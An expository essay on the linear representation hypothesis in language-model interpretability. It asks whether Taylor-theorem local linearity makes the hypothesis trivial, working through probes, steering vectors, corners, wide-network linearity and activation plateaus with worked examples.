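# Does local linearity make the linear representation hypothesis trivially true?

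## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim, and what does differentiability guarantee?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode concepts as directions in the space of their internal activations. Most current research on it concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the idea is older. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that if they took the vector a network had learned for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", the result was close to the vector for "queen". The word vectors seemed to share something like a gender direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stated the idea for neural networks in general. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the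 phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify tools that look for linear structure.

One might suspect that the linear representation hypothesis is trivially true, because any differentiable function is approximately linear over a small enough region, and a language model is differentiable except at some corners. If "the model encodes concepts linearly" meant only this, no network could be a counterexample. Elhage and colleagues wrote that their own version "isn't a trivial claim". Whether they are right depends on which claim one means and on what exactly differentiability guarantees.

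### Activations, logits, probes and steering vectors

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model holds a vector of n numbers called the activation, h, where n is often in the thousands. For the prompt "Long live the", the activation at layer 10 for the word "the" is one point in an n-dimensional space. The encoding is the map from inputs (or from values of a concept) to activations.

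A transformer layer does not replace the activation but adds to it. If one leaves out a normalisation step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do for simplicity, layer ℓ computes

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here Attn, the attention module, brings in information from other token positions. MLP, the multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately, and h′ₗ is the sum of the first two terms. The running total is called the residual stream. If attention at layer 5 adds a vector that marks the subject of the sentence as plural, that vector is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a later layer cancels it.

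After the last layer the model scores each token in its vocabulary. The score, or logit, is the dot product of the final activation λ with a vector γ(y) that belongs to the token y, its unembedding vector. The softmax function then makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Differences of logits are the easiest outputs to work with, because

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

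A difference of 2 means that "queen" is about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as "king". The response f maps an activation at a chosen layer to an output of this kind.

Researchers use two main tools on activations, linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a function w·h + b of the activation h, with weights w and offset b fitted to predict a concept. For instance, a probe fitted on French and Spanish passages should be negative for French and positive for Spanish. (Strictly, the offset makes the probe affine, which means linear plus a constant.) A steering vector is a vector added to an activation to change the model's behaviour. A simple way to compute one is the difference of means. For example, researchers can take the average activation over requests that the model refuses and subtract the average over requests that it answers. Adding the resulting vector should make the model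 refuse more.

A displacement and a probe's weights are both stored as lists of n numbers, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why they should not be treated as the same direction. If the activations are rewritten in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, with A an invertible matrix, a displacement v becomes Av, whereas probe weights w must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A for the probe to give the same readings as before. For example, if v and w are both (1, 1) and A doubles the first coordinate, the displacement becomes (2, 1) and the probe weights become (½, 1). Their dot product is still 2, so the reading is unchanged, but the two lists now point in different directions. Turning a probe into a steering vector therefore also requires an inner product, which fixes lengths and angles.

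### The forms of the hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ in activation space, and if the activation for several features at strengths x₁, x₂ and so on is the sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

*Toy Models of Superposition* treats a feature as roughly a meaningful property of the input, though it offers three working definitions and does not commit firmly to any. It pairs linearity with decomposability, which means that one can describe the activation in terms of features that make sense independently of one another. The formula requires only the last step, from feature strengths to the activation, to be linear. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, since it takes a lot of computation to get from a string of letters to "this is sarcasm". Because feature directions can overlap slightly, a network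 may also hold more features than it has dimensions, which the paper calls "superposition".

They also concede that whether a representation counts as linear depends on which features one chooses. Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that distinguished black pieces from white were right only 62–75% of the time, according to Lee and colleagues, while probes that distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99%. The two descriptions carry the same information once one knows whose turn it is. But a researcher who tested only for black and white would have reported a nonlinear encoding, because the mapping between the two descriptions flips with every move and no single direction can represent piece color throughout the game.

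*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The weak version says that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, and the strong version says that they represent all or the vast majority that way. Smith thinks the evidence supports the weak version well, but considers the strong one speculative and probably untrue. Lee and colleagues simplify the two versions to "some" and "all", which makes the strong one easier to refute. One well-established exception is enough to refute "all", and they list several, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Refuting "the vast majority" would take a census of features, which nobody has. No number of exceptions can refute the weak version, because a single good example is enough to make it true.

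A different division concerns what kind of thing a linear representation is. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three ideas in use:

- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all lie along a common line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read off the probability that a concept takes a given value.
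- **Intervention:** adding a suitable steering vector changes the value of the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Their main theoretical result connects the three forms, at least at the end of the network. If the difference of unembedding vectors for every male–female pair is a positive multiple α of one direction, g, then the formula for logit differences gives α(λ·g) as the log-odds of "queen" over "king". The same g works as a probe for every such pair, with only α varying, so the subspace form (for unembedding vectors) implies the measurement form. Intervention needs a second vector, which has a positive dot product with g and a zero dot product with the direction of any concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues get this vector from g by choosing a particular inner product, which they estimate from the covariance of the unembedding vectors. This inner product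 is the extra ingredient that Yao and colleagues say such a step requires.

Their experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta. They tested 27 concepts, mostly grammatical and semantic relations, plus four pairs of languages and one contrast between common and rare words. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair lined up with it better than random pairs of words did. It did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Park and colleagues then took prompts such as "Long live the", where the most likely next word is "king", and added the male-to-female steering vector at strengths from 0 to 0.4. At 0.2, "queen" was the most likely next word, and by 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five.

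Part of this result was guaranteed. Park and colleagues added the vector to the final activation, and a logit difference is exactly linear in the final activation, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" had to change in proportion to the amount added, whatever the vector. The other results are empirical. A direction estimated from many word pairs might have left those log-odds unchanged, or it might have affected capitalisation as well, but in the tests they show, the log-odds of "King" over "king" stayed the same. The common direction across pairs is also an empirical finding. But Park and colleagues say they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where most work with probes and steering vectors takes place.

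As Yao and colleagues point out, a linear feature may occupy a plane or, in general, a k-dimensional subspace, although "direction" in all these forms suggests a single line. An invertible linear map carries planes to planes just as it carries lines to lines. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) starts from this broader version, the linear subspace hypothesis, which it traces to Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016. This hypothesis holds that all the information a language model has about a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, lies in some linear subspace of its activations. The paper reports that removing a suitable subspace erased most of the information about verbal number. The claim is demanding when k = 1, but every concept in every network satisfies it when k = n, because the subspace is then the whole space.

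### Reading a concept and using it

Probes and interventions also provide evidence about different halves of the network. Lee and colleagues criticize the literature for often conflating two claims. The first, about formation, is that a linear function of the activation recovers the concept after the model has processed an input. This is a claim about the encoding, and the Othello probes are evidence for it. The second, about use, is that the later layers use that representation to produce the output. This is a claim about the response, and only an intervention can test it.

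The first can hold without the second. A probe uses whatever in the activation predicts the label, including information that the rest of the model doesn't use and information about other concepts that correlate with the label. Park and colleagues give the example of a training set in which French text is disproportionately about men. A gender probe trained on this data could also detect French, and would still score well on more data of the same kind.

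"Use" can mean two things. Lee and colleagues propose a falsifiable statement of the hypothesis in which a model uses a representation if a specified intervention on it produces the matching change in the output. This definition does not require the response to be linear. It is met by a model whose answer stays the same as one pushes along a direction and then jumps at some threshold, as well as by a model whose logit difference grows in proportion to the push. Someone who says that the later layers use a concept *linearly* means the second kind of response, and calculus is relevant to this stronger claim.

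### Taylor's theorem

Fix a prompt, a layer and a token position, and let f be the response from the activation there to one number, say the logit difference between "queen" and "king". Taylor's theorem relates the value of f at an activation h to its value after a step d away from h:

f(h + d) = f(h) + ∇f(h)·d + R(d), with |R(d)| ≤ L‖d‖²/2

The step d could be a steering vector times some strength, and ‖d‖ is its length. The gradient ∇f(h) is the list of the n first derivatives of f at h, one for each coordinate of the activation, so the dot product ∇f(h)·d is the change in f that one would predict from the slope at h alone. R(d) is the remainder, the part of the true change that this prediction misses. The bound on it involves the Hessian, the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes as one moves. The norm of the Hessian is the largest factor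 by which it can stretch a vector, and L is any number that this norm does not exceed at any point on the straight segment from h to h + d. (For an output with several components the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, takes the place of the gradient.)

To derive the bound, let g(t) = f(h + td) for t from 0 to 1. The slope of g at t = 0 is ∇f(h)·d, and its second derivative is g″(t) = dᵀ∇²f(h + td)d, which is at most L‖d‖² in absolute value. The remainder is the integral of (1 − t)g″(t) from 0 to 1. Since (1 − t) integrates to ½, the remainder is at most L‖d‖²/2 in absolute value.

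Without the remainder, the theorem gives a constant, f(h), plus a term linear in d. This is an affine approximation, the same type of function as a linear probe. The gradient corresponds to the probe's weights, and d is a displacement. Halving d halves the predicted change but cuts the bound on the error to a quarter, so as the step shrinks, the error becomes negligible relative to the predicted change, provided the gradient is not at right angles to the step. This property, local linearity, requires no assumption about training or concepts, so even a transformer with random weights has it.

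The bound requires second derivatives to exist all along the segment. The original transformer used the activation function ReLU, max(0, z), which is exactly straight on either side of zero but has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps. The bound can therefore fail for a step that crosses the corner. Llama 3 and many other recent models use smooth functions instead.

The range over which the approximation is accurate depends entirely on L in the theorem, and differentiability does not limit the size of L. For example, the functions sin(ks)/k with k = 0.1 and k = 10 are both infinitely differentiable. Both have value 0 and slope 1 at s = 0, so they have the same affine approximation there, which is s. At s = 1 this approximation gives 1. The first function's actual value is 0.998, so the error is about 0.2%. The second function's actual value is −0.054, so the approximation has the wrong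 sign.

One can turn the bound around to get a distance. Step a length s along a unit vector u, and allow the error to be at most a fraction ε of the predicted change. The bound guarantees this as long as

s ≤ 2ε|∇f(h)·u| / L

For the two sine functions L is k, so with ε set at 10% the guaranteed distance is 2 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The actual distances, which we will call linear ranges, are about four times longer, 7.9 and 0.079, because the bound is calculated as if the curvature were at its worst all along the way. The two linear ranges differ by a factor of a hundred, even though by the standards of calculus both functions are equally well behaved at the starting point. A linear range is measured in the units of the activation space, so we can only judge whether it is long or short by comparing it with something else, such as the size of the steps that steering requires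 or the typical distance between the activations of two different prompts.

Taylor's theorem also doesn't guarantee that a direction that works at one activation will work at another. Let f(h) = h₁h₂, the product of two coordinates. The norm of its Hessian is 1 everywhere, so its curvature is bounded. At the activation (0, 1) the gradient is (1, 0), and a small increase in the first coordinate raises the output. At (0, −1) the gradient is (−1, 0), and the same increase lowers it. The function has a good affine approximation near each activation, but no single direction works for both. Talking about "the gender direction" assumes global linearity, in which a single direction or linear map works for every input in some stated distribution, while Taylor's theorem provides a gradient for only one h at a time.

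## Which versions of the hypothesis follow from smoothness alone?

### The triviality argument

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, turned the suspicion of triviality into an argument. They observed that most of the experiments in favour of the linear representation hypothesis are in-distribution, which means that researchers compute a direction from one set of prompts and test it on further prompts of the same kind. Their objection to this evidence has three premises:

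1. Success in-distribution is evidence only of local linearity.
2. Every continuous function is locally linear in a small enough neighbourhood.
3. The hypothesis makes a stronger claim, that each feature has one direction that works globally.

If all three are true, in-distribution success is not evidence that a network satisfies the hypothesis. Tan and colleagues think the hypothesis could be false, and they propose to test it by computing a vector under one kind of prompt and applying it under another.

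The premise about continuous functions holds only for differentiable ones. The function |s| is continuous, but at s = 0 its slope is −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so no straight line fits both sides, however small the neighbourhood. In 1872 Weierstrass presented a function that is continuous everywhere and has no slope anywhere. Continuity does guarantee that f(h + d) is close to f(h) when d is short, so a linear approximation will have a small error. But so will the constant f(h), and approximating f by a constant means predicting that steering does nothing. The error of a linear approximation becomes negligible relative to the length of d only if f is differentiable at h. Language models are differentiable at nearly every activation, so the corrected premise still applies to them there.

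The premise about in-distribution success is harder to repair because it confuses two senses of "local". In Taylor's theorem, "local" means close to one activation, whereas in-distribution prompts are only of the same kind, and their activations can be far apart. In most of their datasets, Tan and colleagues added one vector to about 500 test prompts, at strengths fixed beforehand. If a vector works on most prompts in such a test, the same direction has worked at many different activations and over a step that wasn't chosen to be tiny, neither of which Taylor's theorem guarantees. In-distribution success is therefore better evidence than the argument implies, but only for a claim about that kind of prompt.

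A positive steering slope can be weaker evidence of linearity than it seems. Tan and colleagues summarise a steering vector's effect by fitting a straight line to the average logit difference at seven steering strengths and taking the slope. That slope is also positive when the logit difference stays flat and then jumps at some threshold.

### Corners and jumps

A network that consists only of affine maps and ReLUs is piecewise affine, meaning that it computes one fixed affine function of its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) warn that this does not make the network locally linear at every point, since the input may lie exactly on the boundary between two pieces.

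A formula from earlier work gives the distance to the nearest corner. Let z be the number that a neuron feeds into its ReLU. Within the current piece, z is an affine function of the input with gradient ∇z, so the input must move at least |z| / ‖∇z‖ to bring z to zero. The network is exactly affine inside a ball whose radius is the smallest of these distances over all neurons with a nonzero gradient. For example, if a neuron has z = 0.01 and a gradient of length 2, the nearest corner is at most 0.005 away. In a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, at least one is likely to be close to switching.

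Inside the ball, the remainder in Taylor's theorem is exactly zero. But a zero Hessian at a point does not guarantee that the same linear function holds on the next piece. For example, |s| has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its corner, yet it is not linear. In a transformer with ReLUs, attention and normalisation also curve the function inside the ball, so the radius only marks a region in which the MLPs add no corners.

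Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, have jumps as well. A layer in such a model has many small MLPs, the experts, and a router that scores them and sends each activation to the few with the highest scores. Suppose that a layer uses only its top expert and that two experts have almost the same score at h. A tiny step can reverse their order, and the layer then swaps one expert's output for another's, which may be quite different. At the switch the response is not even continuous. If the score of expert i is rᵢ·h, the distance from h to a tie between experts i and j is

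|(rᵢ − rⱼ)·h| / ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖

which is the ReLU formula with the gap between the two scores in place of z. A jump does more damage to a linear approximation than a corner. Past a corner the error grows gradually with the distance travelled, whereas at a jump the whole error appears at once.

Corners and jumps take up no volume in activation space, so the corrected premise holds at nearly every activation in these models too. But each nearby corner or jump is another reason the neighbourhood in which it holds may be small.

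### Four claims in order of strength

"The response is linear" can mean at least four things, depending on what one may choose after seeing the activation.

| Claim | Content | Does smoothness guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | At each activation the response has a slope, given by a direction that may differ from one activation to the next. | Yes |
| Some radius | For any permitted error, that direction predicts the response out to some distance, which may be arbitrarily short. | Yes |
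| Fixed radius | Each activation's own direction predicts the response, within the permitted error, out to a distance chosen in advance. | No |
| Global | A single direction does this at every activation in a stated distribution. | No |

Each claim implies the ones above it. The pointwise and some-radius claims each restate the definition of a derivative, so every differentiable function satisfies them.

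The fixed-radius claim can fail even for a function with derivatives of every order. For example, it fails for sin(10s)/10 at a radius of 1. For sin(s²), no radius works at every s, because the function oscillates faster as s grows. Near s = 100, it completes a cycle each time s increases by about 0.03.

Activations stay bounded, so they lie in some closed and bounded region. If the gradient is continuous on that region, it is uniformly continuous there, so for any permitted error, a single radius works at every activation in the region. But that radius could be a billionth of the length of a steering vector. This is why the fixed-radius claim requires choosing the distance first, for example the length of the steering vector to be added.

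In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a closely related result about explanations of automated decisions. Suppose a bank uses a model to reject a loan application and gives the applicant the gradient of the model's score at their own data as an explanation. Günther and colleagues compare the set of functions the model could be, given its output for this applicant, with the set that remains once the gradient is also known. They call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex, which roughly means that its members are less able to fit random labels.

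If the model might be any differentiable function, the gradient is not informative in this sense. For any finite set of other points with random labels, some differentiable function fits all the labels and also has the given value and gradient at the applicant's point. The gradient rules out functions that have a different gradient at that point, but it doesn't constrain the model's output for anyone else.

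Günther and colleagues then show two ways to make a gradient informative: assume that the function has low gradients and low curvature, or attest that the explanation is valid throughout a neighbourhood of the point. Both replace what the table calls a pointwise claim with something close to a fixed-radius one. Their setting is tabular data, but the reasoning about random labels doesn't depend on where the vector comes from, so it also applies to a response that takes an activation as its input.

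Tan and colleagues take the hypothesis to make the global claim. A claim is global only relative to some scope, and Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is falsifiable only when it specifies one feature, one model, one location in the model and one distribution of inputs. If the distribution is narrow enough, the global claim may well hold for many features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" as a claim about all features and all inputs.

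### A smooth function with no common direction

The function f(h) = h₁h₂ separates the global claim from all the others. Suppose a model reads film reviews. Let h₁ be 1 if the review contains "good" and −1 if it contains "bad", and let h₂ be −1 if "not" comes before the adjective and 1 otherwise. The product is then the reviewer's verdict, which is 1 for "good" and "not bad", and −1 for "bad" and "not good".

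The gradient of f at h is (h₂, h₁), which gives the following values at the four activations:

| Review | Activation | Verdict | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| "not bad" | (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) |
| "not good" | (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| "bad" | (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) |

Each gradient is accurate near the activation where it was computed. At (1, 1), a step of length s along the gradient changes the output by √2·s + s²/2, and the linear approximation predicts √2·s. The error stays below 10% of the predicted change up to s = 0.28, and the same is true for steps along the gradient at the other three points. So at these four activations f satisfies a fixed-radius claim with a radius of 0.28, about a tenth of the distance from "good" to "not bad".

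However, the four gradients have no common direction. They come in opposite pairs, so they average to zero, and any short step that raises the output at "good" lowers it at "not bad". A steering vector built from the difference of means would also be zero, because the two positive activations average to (0, 0) and so do the two negative ones.

A linear probe does no better. If w·h + b had the right sign at all four points, its values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would have a positive sum, and its values at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would have a negative sum. But the w terms cancel in both sums, leaving 2b each time, so no affine function can classify all four points correctly. The best possible score is three, which h₁ + h₂ − 1 achieves, misclassifying only "not bad".

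This function is well within reach of a real model. The MLPs in Llama 3 multiply one linear function of the activation by another, after passing one of the two through the smooth function swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Because swish(z) − swish(−z) = z, two such neurons are enough to compute the product exactly:

swish(h₁)·h₂ + swish(−h₁)·(−h₂) = h₁h₂

(This leaves out the normalisation step before the MLP.) Whether trained models contain many or few such products is an empirical question, and differentiability has no bearing on it.

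### Smoothness and readability

Suppose the MLP writes the product into the residual stream as a new coordinate, h₃. After that layer, a linear probe can recover the verdict from h₃ without error, which no linear probe could do before that layer. The layer changed how the verdict is encoded, but the response is smooth both before and after it.

A concept is linearly readable if a plane separates the activations for inputs with the concept from the activations for inputs without it. This depends on where the inputs put the activations, while the smoothness of the response depends only on what the later layers do with them, so either property can hold without the other. Suppose French text always gives h₁ = 1 and Spanish text h₁ = −1, and the later layers output 1 if h₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. A probe on h₁ is always right, but the response is flat except for a jump at h₁ = 0, so its gradient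 provides no steering direction. Conversely, if French and Spanish texts produced exactly the same distribution of activations, no probe could distinguish them, even if the later layers were exactly linear.

Applying Taylor's theorem to the encoding doesn't help either. A language model's inputs are strings of tokens, and no string lies a tenth of the way from "king" to "queen", so there is no continuous input to differentiate with respect to. Some concepts, such as temperature or date, do vary continuously. For those, smoothness could at most ensure that the activations form a curve without corners, and such a curve can still bend by any amount.

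Because probes and displacements transform differently, Yao and colleagues conclude that claims about the two can both be correct without supporting each other. They find a similar problem within a single study by Arditi and colleagues, who looked for a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests. Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means and used it in two ways. They added it to activations at its full length, and separately they scaled it to length 1 and removed each activation's component along it. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the vector's length matters only when it is added. Removing the component depends only on the line along which the vector lies, and the size of the step varies between prompts because it depends on how far each activation already extends along that line.

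### Steering a single input

For a single prompt, there is almost always a vector that raises a chosen output when added to the activation. A short enough step along the output's gradient at that activation will raise the output unless the gradient is zero, which happens only at special points. One could therefore find a "direction" for the logit of any token, including tokens unrelated to the prompt.

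It isn't much more impressive if the vector also leaves other outputs unchanged. Suppose someone wants to raise "queen" relative to "king" without changing "King" relative to "king". To first order, this requires a displacement d whose dot product is positive with the gradient of the first quantity and zero with the gradient of the second. These are two linear conditions on a vector with thousands of coordinates, and they have a solution unless the two gradients lie along the same line.

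The same reasoning shows how little it can mean to fit a vector to many prompts. Take 100 prompts and an activation space of 4,096 dimensions. If the 100 gradients are linearly independent, as 100 vectors in so large a space usually are, then the 100 equations

∇f(hᵢ)·d = c

have a common solution d, which raises the output by c at every one of the prompts to first order. The prompts need have nothing in common. In the film-review example this failed only because four gradients had to share two dimensions.

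Steering more prompts can require a longer d. If the gradients all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the shortest d for 100 prompts is √100 = 10 times as long as the shortest d for one. The first-order prediction may be inaccurate for a step that long, so d may fail even on the prompts used to fit it. Testing d on prompts left out of the fit is a better check. If the gradient at a new prompt is at right angles to all the earlier ones, d has no first-order effect there. Success with a difference-of-means vector is harder to attribute to fitting, because researchers compute it from the activations without using the gradients. Differentiability doesn't guarantee that such a vector will steer even one prompt, but a random vector also has some effect. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, along the gradient, so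 the difference-of-means vector should have a larger effect than a random vector of the same length.

### A linear map for every input

We can find a matrix that exactly reproduces a language model's output for a given input and still learn nothing about whether the model is linear. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Golden, starts from the fact that many open models consist of operations that can be written as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. For example, swish(z) is sigmoid(z) times z. Normalisation divides x by a measure of its size. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors that are linear in x, with weights that also depend on x.

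Golden runs the model on a prompt, freezes every A at its value for that prompt, and then takes derivatives. The resulting "detached Jacobian" has one matrix for each token of the prompt. Multiplying each token's embedding (its vector at the input of the model) by its matrix and adding up the results gives the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error. This worked for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Multiplying the input by the ordinary Jacobian in the same way gives a vector far from the output.

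The swish function, which multiplies z by its sigmoid, illustrates this. At z = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731, so freezing it there gives the linear map 0.731z. This map matches swish at z = 1, but it gives 1.46 at z = 2, where the true value is 1.76, and −0.73 at z = −1, where the true value is −0.27. It is not even a first-order approximation at z = 1, because its slope is 0.731 and the slope of swish there is 0.93.

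For any function F and any nonzero vector x, the matrix F(x)xᵀ / ‖x‖² sends x exactly to F(x). An exact linear map for a single input therefore exists even if F is discontinuous. Its existence is a weaker claim than the pointwise one in the table, which requires a derivative.

Golden's matrices are more interesting than the trivial matrix because they come from the gates and attention weights that the model used. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their most important directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". Golden also reports that the matrices have very low rank, but the trivial matrix has rank one, and its only output direction corresponds to the predicted token. The additional directions in Golden's matrices, which correspond to related words that the model did not predict, are therefore better evidence that the matrices reflect the model's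 computation.

None of this carries over to other inputs, so the matrices have to be recomputed for every prompt. That took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on a model with 3 billion parameters. Golden writes that a short distance away the detached Jacobian "will be extremely different". He doubts that this matters much, since real inputs only occupy separate points in embedding space. But steering moves activations to points no prompt would produce. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), called the same property local linearity, though it too claimed a near-exact match only at the input used to compute the matrices. The workshop version's term, "pointwise linear", describes the property better.

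The workshop paper includes one test across inputs. Golden computed the matrices for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer, applied them to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and blended the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This kind of test can provide evidence that a map works on more than one input, but Golden presents it as a pilot, with one example for each of three models.

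### Wide networks

Theorems about very wide networks provide the opposite case, in which approximate linearity is a real discovery. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, hold the input x fixed and treat the network's output as a function of its weights w. Their simplest example has a single input number and one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(w; x) = (1/√m) · [v₁σ(w₁x) + … + vₘσ(wₘx)]

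Here σ is a smooth function such as tanh, each wᵢ starts at a random value, and each vᵢ is fixed at 1 or −1. Each weight affects only its own neuron, so the Hessian with respect to the weights is diagonal, with entries vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x²/√m. The norm of a diagonal matrix is the size of its largest entry, so the norm shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the network gets wider. The gradient does not shrink, because it has m entries, each of order 1/√m, which give it a length of order √(m · 1/m) = 1.

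The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value. With x = 1, the Taylor bound therefore limits the linear approximation's error to 0.77R²/(2√m) when the weights move a distance R. For R = 1, this limit is 0.038 when m = 100 and 0.0038 when m = 10,000. The largest change the linear approximation predicts over that distance is about 0.68 for both values of m, so the limit falls from about 6% of that change to 0.6%.

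For any fixed radius R, a wide enough network is as close to linear as one likes over the whole ball of radius R. The relevant distance is how far training moves the weights, which Liu and colleagues show does not shrink with width. Each of the m weights moves only about 1/√m, so the total distance stays on the order of 1. They use this to reject the common explanation that wide networks look linear in training only because their weights hardly change.

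Zhu, Liu and Belkin (2022), in *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture*, extended the theorem to networks in which connections can run between any layers, as long as they never form a loop. They call the property non-trivial because the remainder of a general function would not be expected to vanish at a finite distance. Their bound on the Hessian is proportional to (log m + R) raised to the power L², divided by √m, where L is the number of layers. For three layers and m = 10,000, the numerator is over a hundred million and the denominator is 100. The theorem therefore describes a limit and guarantees nothing useful at practical widths. However, they also trained a small three-layer network on ten images at widths from 2 to 4,096, and found that the change in the gradients with respect to the weights during training fell roughly in proportion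 to 1/√m, as predicted.

The result does not follow from smoothness alone, because some networks violate it despite being just as differentiable as the ones that become linear. Liu and colleagues show that applying a nonlinear function to the final output stops the Hessian from shrinking with width. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally has a similar effect, though Zhu and colleagues found that a few narrow points do not if wide ones greatly outnumber them.

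But the linearity is in the weights, and the linear representation hypothesis is about activations. In the limit, the output has the form w·φ(x) + f₀(x), where φ can be as nonlinear in x as one likes. The one-layer example shows the difference directly. Its second derivative with respect to the input is

(1/√m) · [v₁w₁²σ″(w₁x) + … + vₘwₘ²σ″(wₘx)]

The m terms have random signs, so their sum grows like √m, which cancels the factor in front. As this network gets wider, its curvature in the weights disappears, while its curvature in the input stays about the same.

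## How far from an activation does the linear approximation hold?

Neither smoothness nor width limits how sharply a trained model's response can curve as its activations move. Researchers therefore have to measure how far the linear approximation holds, and the remainder bound shows which quantities matter.

### The linear range and the gap between concepts

If the response has slope g in the direction of a step, and L bounds its curvature along the way, the Taylor bound keeps the relative error within ε for any step length

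s ≤ 2ε|g| / L

Suppose the response is the logit difference between "queen" and "king", which rises by 2 logits per unit of distance, and L is 0.5. If we tolerate an error of 10%, the linear approximation is guaranteed to hold up to a distance of 2 × 0.1 × 2 / 0.5 = 0.8 units.

Now suppose the average activations for male and female prompts lie 8 units apart. A steering vector from one average to the other is ten times as long as the guaranteed range of 0.8. Over 8 units, the linear approximation predicts a change of 16 logits, but the error bound, Ls²/2, is also 16 logits, so the true change could be anything from 0 to 32. If the averages were only 0.4 units apart, the whole steering vector would fall within the guaranteed range, and the error would be at most 5%.

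Rescaling the activations also changes the radius, but not its ratio to the gap. If every activation were ten times as long and the next layer divided by ten, the model would compute the same outputs. The slope would fall to 0.2 logits per unit and L to 0.005, so the radius would grow to 8 units. The gap would grow to 80, so the ratio would still be 0.1. Activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, so a radius of 0.8 is usually a smaller fraction of an activation's length at layer 20 than at layer 2.

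Measuring the step as a fraction t of the gap avoids units. In the example, the slope with respect to t is 16 logits and the second derivative is at most 0.5 × 8² = 32 logits, so the approximation is good up to t = 2 × 0.1 × 16 / 32 = 0.1. If L bounds the second derivative along this line only, the result is the same in any linear coordinates, including those Yao and colleagues used to show that probes and displacements transform differently.

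The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, and the true range can be several times longer, as it was for the two sine functions. One way to find the true range is to move an activation and record how the output changes.

### Plateaus and stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak and colleagues (2024) moved activations from one prompt towards those from another. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". Let A and B be the activations of the two prompts after the first layer, at the last token. They ran the model on the first prompt, replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved from its original value.

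This distance barely changed near A, jumped somewhere in between, and barely changed again near B. If the response were linear, the distance would grow in proportion to α. Two other pairs of dissimilar prompts gave the same shape, and so did the logit difference between the two predicted words. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions, while other researchers call them activation plateaus.

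Pairs of similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same stable region. But any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance, and the activations of similar prompts may be close together.

A larger sample of prompt pairs gave similar results. Janiak and colleagues divided each curve by its final height, so that a straight line would have a slope of 1 everywhere, and recorded the steepest slope. Pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, even when they had little else in common, as with "Uncle Doc's house," and "back to his quarters,". Pairs whose steepest slope was above 10 ended in different tokens. This is only weak evidence that the regions follow the meaning of the prompts, because after a single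 layer an activation probably still depends mostly on the token at its own position, so the activations of two prompts that both end in a comma would start out close together.

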